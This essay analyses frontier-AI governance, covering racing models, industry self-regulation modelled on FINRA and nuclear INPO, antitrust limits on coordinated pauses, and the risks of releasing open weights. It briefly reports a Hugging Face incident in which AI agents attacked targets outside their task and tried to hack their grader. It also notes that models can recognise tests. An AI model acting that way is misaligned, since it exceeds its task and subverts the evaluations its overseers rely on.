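Later models with different assumptions also find that adding competitors weakens safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). When more firms share the same pool of resources, the industry spends more of it on speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though each expects that reaching AGI will leave it worse off. Mergers can therefore help in some circumstances, which conflicts with governments'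 usual preference for more competition.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much racing between labs adds to the risk of catastrophe in the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power each lab may devote to capability research, chosen to serve the labs' joint interest, would extend the period to 69 months and cut the probability to about 4%. The contest for commercial leadership accounts for about 65% of that difference in risk, and the labs' neglect of the danger they impose on one another accounts for the rest. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 44%.

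Gan took two of the model's inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest at the level that would make labs put half their computing power into research. The model therefore calculates how strong the contest must be if labs race this fast, and how much a common rule would then achieve, but it cannot establish that labs do race this fast.

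### What makes cooperation possible

Askell and colleagues do not think a race to the bottom is inevitable. They identify five factors that make a company more likely to use safeguards while expecting others to do the same, and each factor corresponds to a part of the two-developer game.

| Factor | What it means in the game |
|---|---|
| High trust | The rival is more likely to use safeguards |
| Shared upside | Both net more than 40 when both are careful |
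| Low exposure | A careful developer nets more than 20 beside a careless one |
| Low advantage | A careless developer nets less than 60 beside a careful one |
| Shared downside | Both net less than 30 when both are careless |

With the original payoffs, trust alone changes nothing, because skipping safeguards is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to use them. Once the advantage of skipping shrinks, the choice depends on trust. In the version where customers leave a careless developer for a careful one, using safeguards is the better choice if the developer thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. The factors also explain why drug companies, which gain a great deal from being first, do not usually race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues suggest that law, liability and wary buyers have already made carelessness costly in older industries, and that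 AI differs mainly because it is new.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because a catastrophe would ruin the developers too. It argues that racing raises several kinds of risk and makes opponents more likely to race, so a party acting purely in its own interest should hold back.

Whether self-interest is enough to restrain developers depends on how large the danger is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Any firm that gets ahead of safety exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. Let the hazard be the risk of disaster per unit of time when firms race, *α* the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research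 as a fraction of top development speed. The firms cannot sustain restraint if the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can sustain restraint, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two values, either restraint or racing can last. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both held back, but neither can achieve this alone. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340 for each unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.345 if it races from the start. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, so a danger that is intolerable to the public can still be too small to make them hold back.

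Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can develop new models unseen for long enough builds a lead that its rival cannot erase. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that an outside evaluator with continuing access to internal research could make restraint easier to sustain, since a firm that knows its rival has kept an agreement has a reason to keep it too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information increases the danger, but that information is about capability, and a team that knows its rival is strong is tempted to take fewer precautions. Governments that want transparency to improve safety should therefore care more about revealing how firms behave than about publishing rankings of their capability.

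Even so, faster detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that each suspect their rival might never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop.

In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a similar two-player race described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe round advances a company by 1.5 steps instead of 1, and a disaster wipes out everything it has earned. The experiment linked unsafe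 choices to participants' early habits, their opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and appetite for risk. This is some evidence for the psychology behind the argument, but the participants did not answer to boards, customers or regulators, and their choices could not hurt outsiders.

### When rules help, and when promises are enough

A rule against skipping safeguards can also do harm if the risk is small and the product valuable. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) used a model in *To regulate or not* to try to identify when such a rule helps and when it does harm. Developers in the model either take precautions in every round or never do, and they tend to copy whichever strategy brings larger gains. Skipping precautions makes a developer *s* times as fast but carries a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

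When the prize is close and large, the value of regulation depends on *p*, the chance that skipping precautions leads to disaster, and *s*, how many times as fast developers become by skipping them. If *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, the developers as a group do better by taking the risk, and requiring precautions would only destroy value. If *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), the danger is so great that they take precautions voluntarily. Regulation helps between those values, where the group would gain from precautions but competition leads developers to skip them. For developers who become one and a half times as fast, this range runs from a 33% to a 78% chance of disaster. With more than two developers, the upper limit is higher, because a larger group is more likely to include one that takes the risk and wins. When the prize is far off, careful strategies usually prevail without regulation, and under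 some conditions Han and colleagues would encourage more risk-taking.

A 30% chance of disaster can go unregulated in this model because welfare means the average payoff of the racers. Han and colleagues also tested disasters that hurt the other racers, and for a short race the zones stayed the same, but they did not count harm to the public. If each disaster also did outsiders ten times as much harm as it did the developer, the lower boundary would fall from 33% to about 3%, or (1 − 1/*s*)/11. The upper boundary would not move, because developers would behave as before. The warning against regulating too early is therefore sound for products whose failures hurt mainly their makers, but it has much less force for the catastrophes that motivate rules on frontier models.

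Regulators seldom know *p* in advance, so a later paper by much the same team looks at voluntary commitments. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who may agree to take precautions. A sanction slows down a developer that signs and then cheats, while one that never signs may take risks freely. In much of the zone where regulation is needed, this arrangement produced more safety than punishment alone, and it did not suppress risk-taking where the group benefits from it. It worked whether the other developer or an outside institution imposed the sanction. However, when a developer could punish a cheat only by slowing itself down just as much, some developers signed and cheated anyway.

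In this model, developers can choose whether to join, but those who join must keep the promise. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary to join, but it doesn't bind its members, so the result gives it little support. Gan is even more pessimistic about the accord because, although its audits could reduce risk, it sets no limit on speed and each lab would gain as much from speeding up as before. A unilateral promise achieves little in Gan's model too, because rivals slow down only part of the way in response.

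All these models simplify. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, notes that existing work concentrates on winner-takes-all races, and that joint testing, shared safety benchmarks or an agreement to share extraordinary profits could make cooperation worthwhile. If several companies can prosper with similar models, they gain less by skipping safeguards, and the case for requiring safeguards by law is weaker. The externality argument still holds, because it does not depend on who wins.

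### From competition to rules on release and training

Legislators who accept that competition weakens safeguards still have to decide what to regulate. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential paper, focused on frontier models. It argued that these models are hard to govern because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent the misuse of a deployed model, and a model's abilities can spread quickly through publication, theft or imitation. It called self-regulation an important first step, but concluded that governments would also have to ensure that standards were set, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly through licences.

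Advocates of special rules for releasing model weights argue that a release cannot be undone. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10 chance of containing an unnoticed ability that causes 100 units of harm for every year that people can use it, and that someone discovers the ability after a year. If the model is hosted, the developer can then switch it off, so the expected harm is 10 units. If the weights are public and society needs five years to build defences, the expected harm is 50 units. A fine may deter other developers, but it does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Advocates therefore want compulsory tests, outside review or a period of hosted access before weights are published.

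Besides the economics of competition, this step assumes that people can remove the safeguards from published weights and that the release adds to what they could already do. Open weights also have positive externalities. Researchers and small companies benefit from them without paying the developer, so a company that considers only its own profits might publish too little.

In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would choose together. Real releases fall short of this because they come late, leave some research private and also help foreign rivals. Gan is concerned with labs losing control of what they build, whereas the usual reason for restricting access to model weights is that strangers could misuse them. Openness could conceivably reduce the risk of losing control while increasing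 the risk of misuse.

Training needs rules because a model can pose risks before anyone releases it. In the Hugging Face incident, as Amodei describes it, OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. A rule that applies only at release comes too late for such cases. Amodei therefore wants embedded evaluators to examine training processes as well as finished models. Regulators can use training compute as a practical trigger for these rules, because a developer has to plan and pay for a large training run before the model exists. However, compute measures the size of the project and only roughly indicates the danger.

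How far such rules should go depends on where the danger comes from. Gan distinguishes the hazard of training a stronger model, whose properties are still unknown, from that of keeping an existing model in use, and assumes that the two contribute equally at full speed. Under this assumption, making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, instead of 5%, would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, a much smaller reduction than the common limit on research achieves. If that is right, requiring safeguards during training is not enough, and the law would also have to regulate the speed of development.

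Fudenberg and Koh's two papers also differ on this point. In *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard comes entirely from development, so a firm that stops training creates no further risk and can keep selling what it has built. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a model that is ahead of safety research remains dangerous during a pause until the research catches up. A limit on training could be enough under the first assumption, but under the second, regulators would also need authority over finished models.

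## The case for industry rules backed by government

If competition keeps developers from adopting safeguards on their own, rules must bind all of them, but the government does not have to write those rules. Some reformers propose that developers write common rules and enforce them on one another, while the government requires every developer to join and makes the penalties legally binding. These reformers agree with supporters of voluntary safeguards that companies understand their own models best, but they also agree with advocates of legal duties that companies will not keep unenforced promises when they are competing.

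In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), Mark Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, argues that any regulator of frontier AI faces four problems. Competition pushes safety standards down. The companies have the knowledge needed to judge a model, and they pay higher salaries than the government can. The technology changes faster than statutes do. Finally, nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe, so checks have to come before release. Thomas thinks the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), which American finance has used since 1934, could deal with all four.

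### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that polices broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. It has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it. The system works as follows:

1. Federal law makes membership compulsory. A broker-dealer that leaves FINRA can no longer trade, so it can't escape a strict rule by resigning.
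2. The SEC decides how FINRA must govern itself. At present, most of its directors must come from outside the industry.
3. FINRA writes the rules. A minor change takes effect on publication, and for 60 days the public can comment and the SEC can reverse it. A major revision needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months.
4. FINRA's staff monitor members, examine them and investigate suspected breaches.
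5. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently.
6. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Members pay for all this through fees, so FINRA can offer market salaries and doesn't depend on Congress for money each year.

The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers founded in 2023 to coordinate work on risk, is a possible starting point for industry rules backed by government. According to Thomas, every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it in April 2026. But companies can stay out or leave without legal penalty, no government official approves or amends the Forum's standards, and no statute lets it fine a member or stop a release.

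Thomas proposes that Congress create a supervising agency, recognise the Forum as a self-regulatory organisation, and require every developer above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join. For example, if a model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to complete further tests and fix any problems they revealed before release. If the developer released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency could sue if the Forum did nothing. The agency would have the final say on rules and penalties because the US Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give a private organisation.

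Suspension works only for hosted models, so with open-weight models the Forum would have to act before publication.

Compulsory membership also makes smaller fines effective if it lets inspectors see clearly what companies do. In the two-developer game described earlier, a fine had to exceed 40 to deter a lapse that regulators detected half the time. If inspectors with inside access caught nine lapses in ten, a fine just above 22 would be enough.

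### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the government set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and that private regulators compete to find the best ways of achieving them. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator and follow its rules. The government would audit the regulators and could withdraw the licence of one whose clients failed to achieve the outcomes. Private regulators would have a reason to keep up with the technology, because they could win business by inventing a cheaper or more accurate test.

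Because developers choose and pay their own regulator, the most lenient one may attract the most clients. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking outcomes. That could work for self-driving cars, because they have enough accidents to show which regulator's clients are less safe. Catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons. If a lax regulator let the annual risk of disaster rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the government would still have a 90% chance of seeing no disaster for ten years.

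The government would therefore have to check the regulators' methods as well as their results. Thomas objects that a public body would have to develop and run its own tests to do this, duplicating the private regulators' work. He would rather have a self-regulatory organization carry out the audits itself or tell outside auditors which steps to follow.

Legislators have borrowed parts of the idea. California's Senate Bill 813 would create a commission to license "independent verification organizations", and developers that pass their checks could receive some protection from lawsuits. Participation would be voluntary, so a developer in a hurry could skip the checks. A draft federal bill would instead require frontier developers to undergo audits by such organisations, with a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI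 regulation bill*. Some in the industry fear that audits would expose their trade secrets. The small penalty is a more serious weakness, because $1 million is unlikely to deter a company that has spent hundreds of millions developing a model.

### Evidence from chemicals and nuclear power

In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American chemical industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care. Member companies had to adopt codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. But in its first decade the programme required no independent inspection, and the association did not expel companies that ignored the codes.

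In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the emissions that plants must report to the federal government, weighted by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

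In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They adjusted for firms choosing whether to join, since the programme could otherwise look bad merely because dirty firms signed up. Membership still raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of that decline. One plausible explanation is that membership reassured regulators and neighbours, which left companies under less pressure to clean up.

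In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), however, the same two economists found that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while toxic emissions mostly harm people outside. If so, an AI industry body without sanctions could be good at preventing outages and data leaks, which drive away customers, but bad at preventing harm to third parties.

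Nuclear power is the most encouraging example. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American utilities that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a case study based on interviews and internal documents, describes how teams of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities inspected and graded each plant. INPO then revealed the grades at private meetings of the utilities' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face colleagues who knew about it. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry.

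Peer pressure alone did not always work. INPO, which had no power to shut a plant, criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO told the owner's board that top management was at fault, and the most senior executives soon left.

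The utilities also shared the cost of accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, as Congress amended it in 1988, if damages from an accident exceeded the plant's insurance, every reactor operator in the country could owe up to $63 million per reactor. Each utility therefore had a financial reason to care about safety at other utilities' plants.

American reactors became more reliable. According to industry figures, emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and there was no comparison group of utilities outside INPO. The chemical studies have comparison groups, so they are better evidence about cause and effect. But the programme they tested had hardly any enforcement, so the results are weak evidence about an organisation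 with powers like FINRA's.

| Condition | Chemicals, 1988–2001 | Nuclear power after 1979 | US frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company belongs | No | Yes | No |
| Independent inspectors look inside | Not required | Yes, from INPO and the NRC | Beginning, under the White House accord |
| A regulator can stop a dangerous operation | Yes, but most reported emissions were legal | Yes | No federal regulator has this power by statute |
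| Companies pay for one another's accidents | No | Yes | No |
| Companies compete for the same customers | Yes | Hardly, since most utilities were regional monopolies | Yes, intensely |
| Companies agree on how to measure safety | For emissions | Largely | For few of the worst risks |

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and any one of them could discredit the rest. A law could supply several of the conditions that AI lacks, including shared liability. For example, suppose each large developer had to pay $20 billion if any of them caused a catastrophe, and mutual inspection reduced the annual chance of a catastrophe at the other companies from 1% to 0.5%. Inspecting its rivals would then be worth $100 million a year to each developer, not counting what it might learn about its own faults.

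The last two conditions are harder for legislators to create. Utilities could show each other how they trained their operators without losing customers, but a developer that shows a rival's engineers how it trains its models may give away its lead. An AI version of INPO would therefore probably need inspectors who do not work for any developer, which would weaken the peer pressure that Rees describes. It would also have to grade companies using tests that models can sometimes recognise.

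### Why an agreement to delay may be illegal

Rivals that write common safety rules also risk breaking antitrust law, which exists to make companies compete. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

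Suppose three developers agree to hold back their next models for six months while they fix a flaw. Their customers keep paying for the older models, and no developer has to worry about losing customers to the other two during the pause. This is much like an oil cartel whose members agree to pump less. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, writes that a coordinated pause may be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily treat it as an illegal restriction of output. The legal problem is the agreement, so a developer acting alone may delay a model for as long as it likes.

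Good motives might not make the agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and only Congress can make exceptions. Developers who argued that competition was making AI unsafe would be making almost the same argument.

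Many kinds of cooperation, including joint tests and reports of near misses, carry much less antitrust risk. But the fear of a lawsuit can discourage these too, since a company that loses a private antitrust case may have to pay three times the damage it caused. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and Felstead suggests that antitrust fears may have kept them from sharing unreleased ones. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

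### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). They presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese companies that steal American models or copy them by "distillation" (training a new model on another model's answers). The bill also covers help with biological and other weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that dangerously improves itself.

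Its first exemption would let companies exchange information and assistance about these risks. The second would let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI if they first notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing. They would have to describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need approval or have to wait for a reply.

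A company that relied on either exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purposes played at most an insubstantial part. The attorney general could seek an injunction if the companies failed to prove this, or if their agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall, for example by letting a less careful foreign developer take the lead.

Two details weaken these protections. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, stresses that the bill prohibits price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts, but the bill's text expressly prohibits them only in the exchange of information. For agreements to delay a model, courts would have to rely on the "exclusive purpose" test, which should exclude an ordinary cartel but might not exclude a pause that serves both safety and profit. The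 bill would also keep the companies' notices secret, so customers and smaller rivals might not learn that an agreement existed.

The bill has unusually broad support. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, lists endorsements from Google, the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the America First Policy Institute, and names the Frontier Model Forum as one place where companies could coordinate. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

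Even if it passed, the law would permit agreements but would not require developers to join them or punish those that broke them, so developers would still be tempted to skip safeguards. An SRO created by statute would deal with both problems. Thomas points out that FINRA can coordinate rival firms' conduct without antitrust liability.

### The waiver request and the subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Amodei asked for less than the Banks–Schiff bill would give. He wanted the government to mediate talks between the leading developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he also promised to follow Anthropic in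 admitting embedded evaluators. Each company can admit evaluators by itself, so doing so hardly raises an antitrust question. A joint limit on the speed of development does raise one, which Altman's answer does not resolve.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that an agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions less valuable. As evidence, they cite Amodei's essay, the other leaders' public replies the same day, and a July statement in which senior employees of several labs asked governments to support a slowdown. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone or asking Congress for regulation, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

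The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Public endorsements of an idea by several executives are weak evidence of an agreement, especially when the idea was to ask the government for permission. But the suit gives company lawyers a new reason to keep their executives out of safety discussions with rivals, and that reason could remain even if the plaintiffs lose.

Officials have shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption.

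In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competitors that agree to slow down for safety need special protection. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and published only seven anonymous answers, so these are informed opinions rather than a survey of the profession. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, for example through a "business review", in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One respondent cited the engineers' case to warn against balancing lost competition against safety. Another opposed any exemption, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the right incentives and that the government should regulate them in advance.

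Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing and incident reports. It is a weaker basis for an agreement to delay models, because it does not bind the courts and a subscriber could still sue.

### Whose interests the body would serve

An industry association that depends on its members may set standards they already meet, treat leniently any breaches that would embarrass them all, and write rules that hurt newcomers. Ferguson criticized Amodei's proposals, arguing that regulation would create barriers to entry and protect the leading companies from challenge. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is currently ahead in the race it wants to slow.

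Finance provides examples of self-regulation failing. In 1994 economists found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The dealers' own self-regulatory organization, FINRA's predecessor, was supposed to police them. FINRA and its predecessor also missed the giant fraud run by Bernie Madoff, whose brokerage firm was a member.

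Thomas replies that each scandal led to reform. The SEC required more public representatives on governing boards after the first, and FINRA created an office for whistleblowers after the second. He adds that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, whereas an SRO would have to propose its rules in public and let a government agency overrule them. With perhaps a dozen members, it would also be easier to watch than an industry of 3,000 firms. He argues that the cost of compliance would exclude hardly any newcomers, because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars.

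That last argument is sound for a start-up that wants to train a frontier model from scratch, but it doesn't account for competition between hosted and open-weight models. Developers that sell hosted access could vote to require a long period of hosted testing before anyone publishes weights. The rule might be justified, but it would place no burden on them and would delay their open-weight competitors. Thomas's plan gives every member a seat on the board, so with twelve members it would take thirteen independent directors to outvote them.

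The supervising agency would be the main check on industry-written rules, and it would need its own experts to tell a demanding test from an easy one. Thomas favours a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) partly because the government struggles to hire such experts. He could be right that an agency needs fewer of them to review a dozen companies' rules than to write its own, but an agency with none would have to rely on the developers' judgement of what is safe.

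## The case against restricting weight release and frontier training

Some critics also oppose restrictions on publishing weights or training frontier models because they fear that large developers would write safety rules to suit themselves. Few oppose every rule. Many would accept compulsory tests, audits or liability but object to requiring official approval before each model's release, or to rules that apply to every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Their arguments concern how much harm a release adds, what society loses when weights stay private, who can afford to comply, and who should answer for misuse.

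### How much harm a release adds

If a would-be poisoner can learn from a model only what a library book already explains, withholding the model protects nobody. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea of marginal risk into a six-step method for assessing the misuse of open weights. The table works through one of their cases, the automated search for software flaws that an attacker could exploit.

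| Step | Their assessment in February 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws |
| 2. Measure the existing risk | Attackers already have free tools, such as "fuzzers" that feed a program unusual inputs until it fails |
| 3. List the existing defences | Companies layer their defences, run the same tools themselves and pay outsiders who report flaws |
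| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open-weight model; developers of hosted models would also struggle to tell attackers from defenders |
| 5. Ask how easily society could defend itself | Defenders can use models to improve fuzzers and analyse malware |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and better models do not greatly favour attackers |

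Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models added little risk in this case. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person. But even a large marginal risk justifies a restriction only if the restriction would reduce it, and many such models already ran on a phone or laptop, so it was too late to keep them out of circulation. They favoured acting against the images and the models fine-tuned to produce them instead.

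The paper also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six of them had incomplete analyses. Those six studies did not show by themselves that open weights had made anyone less safe, though their conclusions may still be correct.

The best reply is that such assessments go out of date. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere and opposes the leading laboratories' proposals, wrote that "cyber offense is getting cheaper faster than defenses are getting better". If he is right, the assumptions in the last row of the table no longer hold. By then, OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face. The break-in is a warning that open-weight models may soon be able to do the same, though the models involved were not open-weight.

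Small marginal risks can also add up, as Bengio and colleagues warned, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens the process to boiling a frog. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the risk of a disaster by no more than 10% over existing models. After 20 such releases, each within the limit, the risk could be almost seven times as high.

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best hosted model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so the release added little by comparison, though OpenAI concluded that it could add some new capability. Yet the best models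 in the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A regulator that compares each release only with current rivals could overlook how capable all of them have become. It could avoid this by also comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers. They also leave out scenarios in which AI escapes human control, so the method is little help in judging limits on training, which are partly meant to prevent those scenarios.

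### Why NTIA recommended monitoring

In July 2024 NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out ever restricting them. It counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from hosted models, the risk from other technologies, and the risk from weights that people had already downloaded.

The agency found that no existing model, open or hosted, helped people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons more than the internet already did. A ban would have prevented researchers from gathering the missing evidence. It could also have driven investment abroad and led to a First Amendment challenge, since some lawyers regard publishing weights as protected speech.

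NTIA therefore proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access if the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. Officials would use the most capable hosted models as an early warning, tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability appearing in one of these models and open-weight models matching it. NTIA admitted that without better monitoring, the government might get the evidence for a restriction only after a dangerous model was public.

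Its finding about weapons is no longer a safe basis for policy, given the doubts about biological misuse that led several developers to add safeguards in 2025. Agencies also have less time to act on a warning, since the gap between open-weight and hosted models has "narrowed considerably", according to the threat-actor paper. If an agency needs nine months to turn a warning into a rule, a twelve-month gap lets it finish three months before the weights are released, but with a six-month gap it finishes three months after.

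The government has also acted on the kind of early warning that NTIA envisioned. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. Yet the federal review of cyber-capable models apparently leaves out open-weight models, which are the models NTIA wanted the government to watch.

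NTIA's objections to a general ban still hold, because most open-weight models are far from dangerous and a ban would reduce research and investment. NTIA favored monitoring instead, but it also rejected a hands-off policy. It wanted the government to require audits where appropriate, and it recommended criteria for deciding which models need testing before anyone publishes their weights. Applied to the models of late 2026, its reasoning supports compulsory testing of the most capable ones before publication, and restrictions on those found to add serious danger.

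### What open weights make possible

Some research is impossible through a hosted service. Kapoor and colleagues mention scientists who need a model without safety filters because they simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. Other researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally, or to repeat an experiment after the developer has retired the hosted version. Companies can adapt an open-weight model to a neglected language or to confidential records without sharing their data. Users can also decide what the model should refuse, instead of accepting one company's judgement.

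Restricting weight release could also reduce the variety of models in use. If thousands of products depend on the same hosted model, one flaw can affect them all. Kapoor and colleagues compare this with Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that affected computers worldwide because so many used Intel and ARM-based processors.

The suspension of Anthropic's models in 2026 illustrates the case for independence. Customers lost access because of a decision by the US government, which foreign customers cannot vote out. Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, described the alternatives as "sovereign AI or digital serfdom". He has a commercial interest in this view, because Cohere sells models that customers can run on their own systems. But a hospital or ministry that had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it throughout the suspension.

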